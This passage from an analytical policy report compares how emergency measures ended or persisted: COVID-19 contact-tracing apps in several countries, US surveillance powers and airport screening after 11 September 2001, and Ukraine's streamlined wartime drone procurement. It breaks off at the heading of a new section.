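In a central design, the health authority can link the codes to people. Users of Singapore's TraceTogether registered with the government, and their phones exchanged encrypted codes and deleted them after 25 days. If a user uploaded the codes for contact tracing, authorised officers could decrypt them, according to Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme. In a parliamentary reply, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, the minister in charge said that when a user left the scheme, the government deleted their registration details within five working days but kept any records they had already uploaded (Balakrishnan, 2021). After the deletion, nobody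 could decrypt the codes that other devices had collected from that user. Australia's COVIDSafe app, which the government announced on 14 April 2020 and released 12 days later, used the same underlying protocol, according to *Comparative analysis of China's Health Code, Australia's COVIDSafe and New Zealand's COVID Tracer Surveillance Apps*.

Apple and Google limited governments' choice between these designs, and in effect settled a privacy question that legislatures were still debating. Apple restricts how apps use Bluetooth when they are not open on the screen, and it relaxed the restriction only for apps that used its joint system with Google. Britain first tested a central app on the Isle of Wight, but dropped it in June 2020 after it failed to detect most iPhones.

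### What the apps achieved

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from England and Wales. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, when about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. The app sent about 1.7 million alerts, and roughly 6% of the people who received one later reported a positive test, close to the rate among contacts whom human tracers found.

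The researchers estimated the number of cases averted in two ways. The first was a model that combined the number of alerts, the share of recipients who were infected, the speed of the alerts and how well people followed the advice to quarantine. The figure for adherence was largely a guess, because surveys had put it anywhere from 11% to more than 80%. The researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward transmission. The second method compared neighbouring local authorities that had similar case rates before the launch but different levels of app use afterwards. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, later extended the model to the app's whole first year.

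| Method | Period | Cases averted | Range | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | October–December 2020 | 284,000 | 108,000–450,000 | 4,200 |
| Comparison of neighbouring areas | October–December 2020 | 594,000 | 317,000–914,000 | 8,700 |
| Extended model | September 2020–September 2021 | 1 million | 450,000–1.4 million | 9,600 |

About 1.9 million people tested positive in the first period, so the app reduced cases by 13% on the first estimate and 24% on the second. Only 28% of people used the app, and both people must have it for it to record a contact, so if people mixed at random it would have covered only about 8% of contacts (0.28²). It could still reduce cases this much because small cuts in transmission compound. If each infected person passes on the virus after about five days, a 2% cut in transmission lowers daily cases by about a quarter after 75 days (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74).

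The comparison between areas could be wrong if people in places with high app use were also more careful in other ways. Matching areas on their earlier case rates removed the link between app use and cases before the launch, which makes this less likely, though behaviour could still have diverged later. On 29 October 2020, a new version of the app lowered the risk threshold and sent 2.9 times as many alerts per case, and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model's estimate would rise almost automatically, because the model assumes that more alerts avert more cases. The rise in the comparison between areas is stronger evidence that the app reduced cases, although a national lockdown began around the same time.

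The first-year estimate is weaker because it relies on the model alone. The UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app, was one of the authors' employers. The evidence suggests the app had some benefit, but the size of that benefit is uncertain by at least a factor of three.

COVIDSafe did far worse. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers contact-tracing technology in the Western Pacific, describes a study of adult cases in New South Wales between May and November 2020. The app detected 15% of the close contacts it should have found, and only 39% of the contacts it suggested were genuine. It found 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed, or 0.07% of the total, and checking its suggestions took up the tracers' time.

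Health Minister Mark Butler said the app cost more than A$21 million and found only two infected people whom tracers had not already identified (Australian Department of Health, *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted*, 2022). Butler was criticising the previous government, but the figures in Information Age's *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app* add up to his total: A$10 million for development, A$7 million for advertising, A$2.1 million for maintenance and over A$2 million for staff.

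The British and Australian results are not directly comparable. The Australian study counted the contacts the app found, whereas the British researchers estimated how many infections the app prevented. New South Wales also had few enough cases for human tracers to reach most contacts without the app. In England and Wales, Kendall and colleagues found that human tracers reached fewer contacts per case when infections rose, while the app could handle the increase. A contact-tracing app probably adds most when human tracers have more cases than they can handle.

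Privacy also made the apps harder to evaluate. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous, aggregated data, so they could not follow what individuals did after an alert. Norway's first app collected contact data centrally. This allowed Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) to measure its performance directly in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*. They put its technical efficacy at 80% and estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts it discovered could not have been identified by human tracers. Norway suspended the app after about two months because the country's data protection authority objected.

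### How the apps closed

Australia ended data collection through COVIDSafe on 16 August 2022. The health department reported on 12 October that it had deleted all the app data from the national store, and the law governing the app was automatically repealed on 16 November, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023). The privacy regulator undertook to check that the department had met its obligations.

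The app for England and Wales closed on 27 April 2023. The server had kept each uploaded key for only 14 days, so there was little personal data to delete. The government can keep anonymous data about the epidemic for 20 years before reviewing it, according to the UK Health Security Agency.

Germany put its Corona-Warn-App into hibernation mode in 2023. Users could no longer warn one another after 30 April, and the app disappeared from the app stores a month later. Those who already had it could keep their vaccination certificates and contact diaries (Bundesregierung, *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*). When a petitioner asked for the app to continue, the Bundestag (2023) replied that the government could in principle reactivate it from hibernation.

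By the time of that reply, in November 2023, much of the system the app relied on had been shut down. Most US states ended their alerts on 11 May, when the public health emergency expired (Powers, 2023, *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states*). The Association of Public Health Laboratories shut down the national servers that stored keys and verified test results. When a health authority turned off its system, iPhones automatically deleted the exposure data they had collected, according to 9to5Mac. Wehealth's *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications* told users that the underlying system would stop working for its app on 18 September 2023. That autumn Google removed the exposure notification settings from Android, 9to5Google reported. Germany could still have restarted its own servers, but Apple and Google would probably have had to restore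 their part before the app could send warnings again.

Singapore kept its systems ready for longer. By February 2023 it had largely stopped using TraceTogether and SafeEntry, a companion system that recorded visits to buildings. The health ministry had already deleted identifiable data from its own servers, Mothership (2023) reported, but the government kept registration details so that it could restart both systems quickly if a dangerous variant appeared. It determined that it would no longer need to do so from 5 January 2024, deleted the details and dismantled the servers, according to the digital development ministry (MDDI) notice *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The government kept TraceTogether data on one murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later. In *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add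 transparency* (2024), the technology site Techgoondu called for an audit of the deletion, which outsiders could not otherwise confirm.

### Data used for other purposes

Singapore's police had obtained the data in the murder case from a system that the government had promised to use only against COVID-19. In January 2021 the government acknowledged the police access and apologised, but it planned a law to allow such access in specific cases, Fortune (2021) reported. Parliament passed the law that February. It limited use of the data to contact tracing and to investigations and trials for serious offences, and it required the data to be deleted once a minister decided that the systems were no longer necessary. This was function creep followed by conversion with added controls. Police had previously relied on their general powers to demand evidence, so the law narrowed what they could lawfully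 do, but it also abandoned the promise under which people had installed the app.

German police obtained data from a different kind of system, a private app called Luca that recorded the names and contact details of guests at restaurants and events. The data could be decrypted only if both the venue and a health authority cooperated. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. According to Luca's operator, the local health authority helped them by acting as though there had been an infection at the restaurant. The restaurant released its guest data, and police contacted 21 people. German law allowed the use of this data only for contact tracing, and the prosecutors apologised in January 2022.

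In China, local officials misused a system that controlled people's movements. A green health code on a person's phone allowed them to travel and enter public places, while a red one could mean quarantine. In June 2022, people who had lost access to savings in rural banks in Henan province tried to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, and many found that their codes had turned red. The city's disciplinary authorities later said that officials had assigned red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority, and punished five officials. This was a more direct form of function creep than a police request for records, because officials used the system's power to restrict movement and did not need to extract data from it.

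Israel did the reverse and used security data for public health. In March 2020, the government issued emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, use phone data it already collected for counter-terrorism to trace infected people's contacts. In April, the High Court ruled that the tracking could continue only under a statute, and the Knesset passed one that summer. In March 2021, the court restricted the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human tracers. The government authorised it again for a few days when the Omicron variant appeared that November, and let the authorisation lapse in early December.

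### Why most apps could be switched off

Technical limits explain the reuse of data much better than they explain the closures. In Germany, the Corona-Warn-App and Luca operated at the same time under the same police and courts. The Corona-Warn-App's server had no list of names to give investigators, while Luca's guest records could identify witnesses. But Singapore and Australia also closed their apps, even though both used central designs. The Apple and Google design also did not prevent new uses for the software itself. In July 2023, the CDU/CSU, the main opposition group in the German parliament, asked the government in *Bilanz der Corona-Warn-App des Bundes* (2023) whether it had considered turning the Corona-Warn-App into a vaccination record, a general emergency-warning service or a digital patient file.

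Purpose limits in law have a mixed record. They did not stop the authorities in Mainz, and Singapore's parliament wrote its limit only after the police had used the data. Duties to delete data worked better, at least according to the governments that carried them out. But the laws in Australia and Singapore set no fixed date for closing the app, because a minister first had to decide that the system was no longer necessary. Closing an app did not require a statute. The German party Die Linke had wanted a law fixing the Corona-Warn-App's functions, according to the preamble to Bundesregierung's *Erfahrungen mit der Corona-Warn-App*, but the government closed the app without one. According to the Virginia Department of Health's *COVIDWISE Exposure Notifications App to be Retired*, the department had promised from the beginning to take its app down when it was no longer necessary, and did so.

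Falling use explains the closure of Britain's app better than it explains the closures in Germany and Australia. The number of British phones with contact tracing switched on peaked at 13.9 million in June 2021 and fell to 10.6 million by late September, after a summer of frequent alerts that newspapers called the "pingdemic". In a statement quoted in KentOnline's *NHS Covid 19 app to close down after three years* (2023), the NHS said that users entered fewer positive results and the app sent fewer alerts once free testing had ended for most people. Germany closed its app while many people still wanted it. In a representative survey by the industry association Bitkom (2022), 37% of people in Germany still used the app in December 2022, and 61% of its users wanted development to continue beyond the spring. Australia kept COVIDSafe for 15 months after the app's data store last received new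 data, in May 2021, and closed it only under a new government, which could present the app as its predecessor's failure.

The fourth explanation, that nobody's income or powers depended on the apps, is not entirely true. SAP and T-Systems had contracts to build and run Germany's Corona-Warn-App. Those contracts ended on 31 May 2023, the day before the app was put into sleep mode, according to *Corona-Warn-App im „Schlafmodus“*. Both companies earned income from the app, but they had much larger businesses, and the government would have had to sign new contracts to keep paying them. Wehealth had a stronger reason to continue. Halai's *Exposure Notifications in the US after Public Health Emergency* explained that Wehealth ran its own key server and kept its alerts working after most American states had stopped, but could not continue without Apple and Google. A supplier's interest in continuing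 therefore makes little difference if somebody else controls an essential part and has no reason to maintain it.

The company that ran Luca controlled its own product, and it turned the app into a payment service for restaurants after most German states let their contracts lapse in 2022. A contract to run a large NHS data platform likewise gave the supplier a reason to seek work beyond the pandemic.

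Contact-tracing apps were also easier to close because removing them caused little disruption, as the two-threshold model would predict. The apps had supplemented human tracers, so a health department that closed one did not have to rebuild an older service, and by 2023 most departments were ending routine tracing altogether. Most of the apps also lacked a powerful beneficiary, and with so few countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of these two factors.

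Israel's security service had its own reasons to keep its phone data, as agencies given surveillance powers after 2001 often did. The database had never depended on the pandemic, so the service kept it when its permission to use the data for tracing infections lapsed.

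## Sunset clauses and permanent agencies: surveillance and airport security after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created new surveillance powers, new databases and a new agency to screen air passengers. Congress gave some of the powers sunset clauses, so they would expire unless it renewed them. Other measures began in secret or had no end date. The table shows what had happened by late 2026 to twelve of the measures created after the attacks.

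| Outcome | Measure | Start | End or present status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 14 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act | October 2001 | Ordinary law since March 2006 | Congress removed their expiry date |
| Permanent | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | November 2001 | Still operating | Congress created it without an end date |
| Permanent | Millimetre-wave body scanners | 2007 (trials) | Still in use | New software answered the main privacy objection |
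| Permanent | Face matching at checkpoints | 2017 (trials) | Still in use | It speeds up a check that officers already made |
| Serial extension, then lapse | Section 215, business records | October 2001 | Lapsed March 2020 | The two chambers did not agree on a renewal |
| Serial extension, then lapse | Section 702, foreigners' communications | July 2008 | Lapsed June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 | Dispute over searches for Americans' messages |
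| Withdrawal | Total Information Awareness | 2002 | Defunded September 2003 | Public alarm about mass data-mining |
| Withdrawal | Colour-coded terrorism alerts | March 2002 | Replaced April 2011 | The warnings were too vague to act on |
| Withdrawal | NSEERS, registration of foreign visitors | September 2002 | Suspended April 2011, abolished December 2016 | Other systems recorded the same data |
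| Withdrawal | Backscatter body scanners | 2007 (trials) | Removed by mid-2013 | The maker could not supply privacy software in time |
| Withdrawal | Bulk collection of phone records | October 2001 | Ended November 2015 | A leak, critical reviews and a new law |
| Withdrawal | Shoe removal for all passengers | August 2006 | Ended July 2025 | Officials cited better screening technology |

Like other famous cases, these are better for comparing how measures end than for estimating how often they last.

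### Fourteen provisions lose their expiry date

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks. Most of the Act was permanent from the start, but Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. One let criminal investigators and intelligence officers share the results of wiretaps. Another let one judge issue a warrant for emails stored anywhere in the country.

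Officials argued that the old barriers to sharing information had helped the hijackers escape notice, and few legislators wanted to restore them. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent in March 2006 and kept an expiry date for only two. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, Section 215, let the FBI demand business records with a court order.

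The 2006 law combined conversion with added controls. It ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of Section 215 and of national security letters, which let the FBI demand records without a judge's approval. The first audit of the letters, in 2007, found that the FBI had misused them and under-reported how many it sent.

The two provisions that remained temporary lapsed in 2020, while the other 14 never came up for renewal again. The lapses are weak evidence that sunset clauses eventually work, because Congress had kept expiry dates for the powers it trusted least.

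### Phone records under Section 215

The text of Section 215 did not mention its most controversial use, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting them in late 2001. The records showed which numbers were connected, when and for how long, but not what people said. At first the programme had no court approval, and the President reauthorised it every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, approved it under Section 215. The court generally heard only from government lawyers, and it renewed the order about every 90 days.

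Section 215 covered records relevant to an FBI investigation. The government argued that all the call records were relevant because analysts could not find terrorists' calls without first having the full set. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch, rejected this argument in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) for four reasons. The records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. Calling the entire nation's records "relevant" left the word without any limit. Phone companies had to hand over new records every day, although the law covered only records they already held. And the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

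The court's orders did restrict searches. Before an analyst could search for a phone number, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search could reach about a million people (100³). The NSA kept the records for five years.

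Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 while the programme was running. The government wrote classified reports on bulk collection for these debates, in 2009 and 2011, and the Director of National Intelligence later released them, according to the legal research site beSpacific. Members of Congress therefore had some access to the facts, but voters did not, and nobody could have guessed from reading the statute what it authorised. The government argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215. The board disagreed, partly because accepting that argument would prevent the public from holding legislators responsible for their choices.

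The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. That August, a FISA court judge explained the court's legal reasoning for the first time, more than seven years after the court first approved the programme. The court's frequent renewals had done little to test that reasoning because nobody in the courtroom argued against it. Former judges told the board that they were comfortable hearing only one side on individual wiretaps, but would have made better decisions about whole programmes if they had heard opposing views.

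The board, which could read classified files, concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also found no evidence that officials had intentionally abused the records. It objected to the programme's legal basis and to the risk of keeping such a collection when it achieved so little.

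Two of the five members disagreed with the report's conclusions, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Supporters valued the programme partly as insurance, since it could quickly show whether a plotter abroad had contacts in the United States. Officials also argued that it could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, who had phoned a known al-Qaeda number in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA had already intercepted calls to that number, and an ordinary request for the records of one phone line might have revealed the caller. The insurance argument is harder to test, because a tool could be valuable even if it has never been needed, but the same argument would justify almost any collection of data.

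### The replacement and its two leads

In May 2015, a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The section was due to expire on 1 June. Senate leaders wanted to renew it unchanged but did not have the votes. It lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The deadline gave reformers leverage because supporters of Section 215 also needed a new law. Bulk collection stopped that November.

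Under the new law, phone companies kept the records. Once the FISA court approved a suspect's number, the NSA could obtain records within two steps of it. The NSA still received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, for about 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new system, because phone companies had sent some records it had no right to receive. It suspended the programme in early 2019.

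A second review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the programme's cost at about $100 million. The programme produced only two unique leads, according to a *New York Times* headline reproduced on the board's *Events and Press* page. The FBI looked into one and took no further action, while the other led to an investigation. The new law fixed much of what was wrong with the programme's legal basis but did not make the phone records more useful.

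Even so, the administration asked Congress in August 2019 to make the power permanent, arguing that it might be useful again. An agency loses almost nothing by keeping a power it does not use, so officials have little reason to give one up. Edward Felten, a member of the board, called on Congress in March 2020 to let the power expire.

It expired that month, along with the rest of Section 215, because Congress did not finish renewing it, not because Congress had weighed the board's findings and voted to end it. The House passed a renewal and the Senate later passed a different version, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House never held a final vote. Investigations that had begun before the deadline could continue under the old power. For new ones, the law returned to a narrower version from before 2001, which covered only a few types of business, such as hotels and car-rental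 companies.

### Section 702 after the deadline

Section 702 also grew out of a secret programme. In October 2001, President Bush allowed the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders, and *The New York Times* revealed this in 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 the following year.

Under Section 702, the government can require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad. Once a year the FISA court reviews the government's general procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it, but the court does not approve each target. The privacy site anoni.net reports that there were 349,823 targets in 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). When a target writes to an American, the government obtains that message too, and the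 FBI can later search for the American's name or email address without a warrant.

Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, the House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal overnight, then agreed at about 2 a.m. to extend the law to 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). Congress later moved the deadline to 12 June.

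On 29 April, the House voted 235–191 to renew Section 702 for three years. The bill required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval, but not a warrant, before searching for an American (KIOS, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). To win over some Republicans, the House speaker had added an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate's Republican leader had already ruled out. On 5 June, the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*), with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June, the House failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and Section 702 expired the next day.

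Surveillance has so far continued despite the statute's expiry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until their own expiry dates, and legislators say the FISA court issued a one-year order in March. That order runs until 17 March 2027, and companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began refusing to comply.

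If the order expires without a replacement, the effect will be much larger. The government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly prepare hundreds of thousands of such applications, and many current targets would probably not meet that standard.

Officials say the law helps them stop terrorist plots, cyber intrusions and foreign espionage. Michigan Public (2026) reported a government figure that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. That figure shows how heavily analysts use the information, but not how often it changed a decision or stopped an attack. The oversight board's July 2014 report on Section 702 provides better evidence. The board found the programme valuable, and in about 30 of the cases it reviewed,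 information from Section 702 had revealed a previously unknown terrorist or plot.

Many critics accept that the collection is useful and object mainly to the searches for Americans. The Los Angeles Times noted that the FBI broke its own rules when it searched for information related to the racial justice protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A letter from more than two dozen groups, described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, also cites searches involving 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups want agents to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that it would be a mistake to require a second approval for information the government already holds.

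The FBI says it has fixed the problem. Its official count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and its director says that more than 99% comply with the rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary republished by Homeland Security News Wire, disputes this, citing press reports of a FISA court ruling. According to those reports, agencies used filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, the official count is too low, and auditors could not have checked the unlogged searches. The ruling would help settle this, but the government had not released it.

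Politics has affected the deadline as much as evidence about the programme. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed in the spring after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Some senior Democrats now want to renew the powers before the new Congress meets in January. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill, which would make it easier to pass but prevent a separate vote on a warrant requirement.

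### Airports: a permanent agency with changing tools

Before 2001, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. Congress created the TSA in November 2001 to take over the job and funded it partly through a fee on every ticket. The agency has since added technology that nobody had proposed at the time, usually without a new law.

The first body scanners used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) came in two types. Backscatter machines used low doses of X-rays, and millimetre-wave machines used radio waves. Both showed an officer in another room a detailed image of the passenger's body. The TSA bought many more of them after a man tried to detonate explosives in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have asked for public comment before making the scanners a routine part of screening. The court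 let the TSA keep using them while it went through that process, and the agency did not issue its final rule until 2016.

Congress required software that showed a generic outline instead of the passenger's body. The maker of the backscatter machines could not supply it by the deadline, so the TSA removed them and kept the millimetre-wave machines. Congress had met the objection to naked images, but passengers still went through a scanner.

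The shoe rule lasted much longer, though it was never popular. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up a flight with explosives in his shoes, and in August 2006 the TSA began making all passengers take off their shoes. It later exempted travellers who had passed a background check. It ended the rule for everyone else in July 2025, citing better technology and other layers of security. The rule may have lasted almost 19 years partly because an official who drops such a rule gets little credit for shorter queues but could be blamed for an attack.

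Face matching is now spreading in a similar way. A camera compares the passenger's face with the photo on an identity document, which officers used to do by eye. The TSA planned to extend the system to more than 400 airports. It says that passengers can refuse and that it normally deletes the photos soon after the match. Critics reply that many passengers do not know they can refuse, and that the agency could later use the cameras for other purposes.

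The TSA's defenders cite the weapons it finds, including more than 6,600 guns at checkpoints in 2024. Most of these guns were in carry-on bags, which airports already X-rayed before 2001, so they are weak evidence for the value of the newer tools. In tests reported in 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past TSA officers in 67 of 70 attempts. Screening could still deter attackers who do not know how often it fails, but nobody can count the attacks it deters.

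### Programmes that ended but left something behind

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research programme meant to find terrorists by searching for patterns in travel, financial and other records. Newspapers drew attention to it in late 2002, and Congress passed a law in September 2003 that stopped its funding. A classified part of that law allowed some of the research to continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006, *National Journal* reported that at least two of the programme's projects had moved, under new names, to a research office linked to the NSA.

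The registration system, NSEERS, applied to men and boys aged 16 and over from 25 countries, all but one of them mostly Muslim. Officials fingerprinted and interviewed more than 80,000 who were already in the country and began deportation proceedings against over 13,000. Civil liberties groups found no terrorism convictions that had resulted from it. In 2011 the government removed every country from the list because newer border systems collected the same information automatically. But it kept the regulations, so a later administration could have restarted registration by adding countries again. It abolished them in December 2016, a month before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country.

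The colour-coded alerts never fell to either of the two lowest levels. In 2011 the government replaced them with specific alerts that expire on a stated date.

### What separates the measures that lasted

Permanent agencies ran nearly every measure in the table, including those that ended, so having a permanent agency does not distinguish the measures that lasted from those that didn't. It matters more to whether a task continues than to whether any one tool stays in use. The TSA gave up backscatter machines and shoe removal but still screens passengers, and the NSA lost its bulk phone records program but still monitors suspected terrorists.

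Publicity helped end a measure mainly when the measure had been secret or alarmed an organised group. The phone-records programme ran in secret for almost 12 years and ended less than two and a half years after the leak. Total Information Awareness lasted less than a year after it became widely known. By contrast, the requirement that passengers remove their shoes was always public and lasted nearly two decades.

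The type of review also matters. The FISA court repeatedly approved the phone-records programme in secret, whereas the oversight board examined it independently and published its findings. The board's two 2014 reports offer the best available comparison. The board found little value in the phone records and considerable value in Section 702. Congress ended bulk collection the next year but kept renewing Section 702. The comparison is imperfect because the phone programme collected the records of nearly all Americans, while Section 702 targets foreigners, who have few defenders in Congress.

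Having a clear substitute was the most common feature of the measures that ended. This was true of five of the seven that had stopped by 2025: the collection of phone records, the colour alerts, NSEERS, the backscatter scanners and shoe removal. Officials could drop these measures and still pursue the same purpose. Section 215 is the clearest case of a power that lapsed without an equivalent, though investigators could still use subpoenas and national security letters. Section 702 would be a much larger loss in March 2027, because no other statute lets the government collect on this scale. The Congressional Research Service notes that two Senate committee chairs anticipated this in June 2026 and asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would return the surveillance to presidential authority, as in 2001.

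## Removing steps from weapons purchasing: Ukraine's wartime rules and how long they can last

Under its wartime rules for buying drones, Ukraine's government has removed or shortened almost every check between the manufacturer and a combat unit. Most of these rules have no expiry date of their own. They last as long as martial law, which began with Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 and which parliament extends every three months. By contrast, Congress gave Section 702 its own expiry date, so legislators had to debate surveillance whenever that date approached.

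### From workshop to unit

Under the ordinary rules, a company with a new weapon first needed codification, the formal registration that lets the state supply a weapon to the forces at public expense. A product could not go through codification unless a military body had confirmed a need for it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The state customer, the body that buys for the forces, also had to approve the technical specifications.

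The company then needed a contract. The think tank StateWatch describes the procedure under the defence procurement law in *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026), its comparison of how state bodies buy drones. In the National Guard, for example, supply officers estimated the need and the price and proposed the purchase for a three-year plan. A ministry agreed the plan with parliament's defence committee and sent it to the Cabinet. A military unit then invited registered suppliers to apply, compared their offers and negotiated with them. A panel of at least five people had to run the purchase. When the goods arrived, representatives of the state customer inspected and accepted them.

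A Ukrainian company that makes a small battlefield drone now faces much less:

| Step | Ordinary rule | Wartime rule for Ukrainian-made tactical drones | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of need | The military confirms that it needs the model | None before codification | March and November 2026 |
| Specifications | The state customer approves them | The maker approves and registers them | March 2026 |
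| Testing and codification | Separate approvals and repeated checks of test results | The ministry checks the maker's documents and test results within ten working days | November 2026 |
| Choice of supplier and price | Cabinet-approved plan, then formal negotiations run by a panel | The buyer sets its own procedure, usually a direct contract | 2022–2024 |
| Acceptance | Representatives of the state customer | The maker's quality certificate for each item | February 2025 |

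Buyers still negotiate prices, but they no longer have to invite several registered suppliers and have a five-member panel judge the offers. They may leave the purchase to one authorised official or a panel of three.

### How the Cabinet removed the steps

The Cabinet made these changes by resolution, beginning with emergency purchasing rules on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. Resolution 1275, which it adopted that November, lets weapons buyers set aside the procedures in both the defence and the public procurement laws.

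In March 2023, the Cabinet started a two-year experiment in buying Ukrainian-made drones and electronic warfare equipment, which jams or disrupts enemy signals. According to StateWatch, the law had not previously set out how the state should buy and supply drones, so the experiment let private companies increase production to hundreds of thousands a year. The experiment was due to end on 27 March 2025, but in December 2024 the Cabinet replaced it with a procedure that lasts until martial law ends, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law*. The new procedure let unit commanders buy drones without asking the General Staff or their own supply services.

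Two months later, in Resolution 176 of 12 February 2025, the Cabinet allowed units to accept drones without the state customer's representatives (UNN's *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment*). The maker instead certifies that each drone meets its declared specifications and is responsible if the certificate is wrong (Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*). From October 2025, units could buy motors, batteries and other parts directly, and suppliers no longer had to assemble the full set of documents for a codified product (LB.ua's *Шмигаль* (2025)).

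On 2 March 2026, the Cabinet separated codification from purchasing plans, so a maker could have a product codified whether or not the state intended to buy it, as the law firm Sayenko Kharenko explains in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). This makes lenient codification less dangerous than it sounds, because a poor drone on the register does no harm until somebody orders it. The change also makes the purchasing decision more important, and the Cabinet had already simplified that decision.

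The amendments of November 2026 partly overlap with the March reform. Drone makers no longer have to obtain a notice of need from the General Staff or the relevant command, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has simplified the regulations governing drones, electronic warfare equipment, and explosives*. The prime minister likewise announced that makers would no longer have to wait for the military to confirm a need for their model (Interfax-Ukraine's *Government simplifies drone, EW codification, sets 10-day limit for EW systems*). The March reform had supposedly abolished that wait already. Most likely, a similar requirement survived in the separate rules for drones, and some makers kept waiting for another eight months.

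The November rules also set the deadline of ten working days, which starts when the ministry receives the maker's documents. Officials must still verify the drone's specifications and test results. Explosives must also pass demonstration tests that the ministry judges adequate. The government therefore kept more of the review for explosives, because a defect in them could kill the users.

### Testing in combat

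In 2026, Ukraine added a procedure for buying experimental products. Until then, these products had reached units piecemeal, because the Ministry of Defence had no legal way to buy them for trials. By 15 April, the Cabinet had approved a pilot under which the ministry can buy a new product quickly and give it to units to test in combat. Only products that prove effective there can enter the army's supply plans, according to *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), a notice from the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP). Shevchuk reports in *A new model for rapid defence procurement is being launched in Ukraine* that the pilot also covers software.

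The pilot moves the check to after first use, so the soldiers who run the test bear the risk that the product fails. But the evidence is better than a factory test could provide, since no test range reproduces Russian jamming. NACP found one serious gap in the draft, which set no criteria for choosing which products to buy for trials. Officials could therefore have favoured a particular maker before any unit had tested anything. The ministry accepted NACP's recommendation to fix this.

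### What the ministry's figures show

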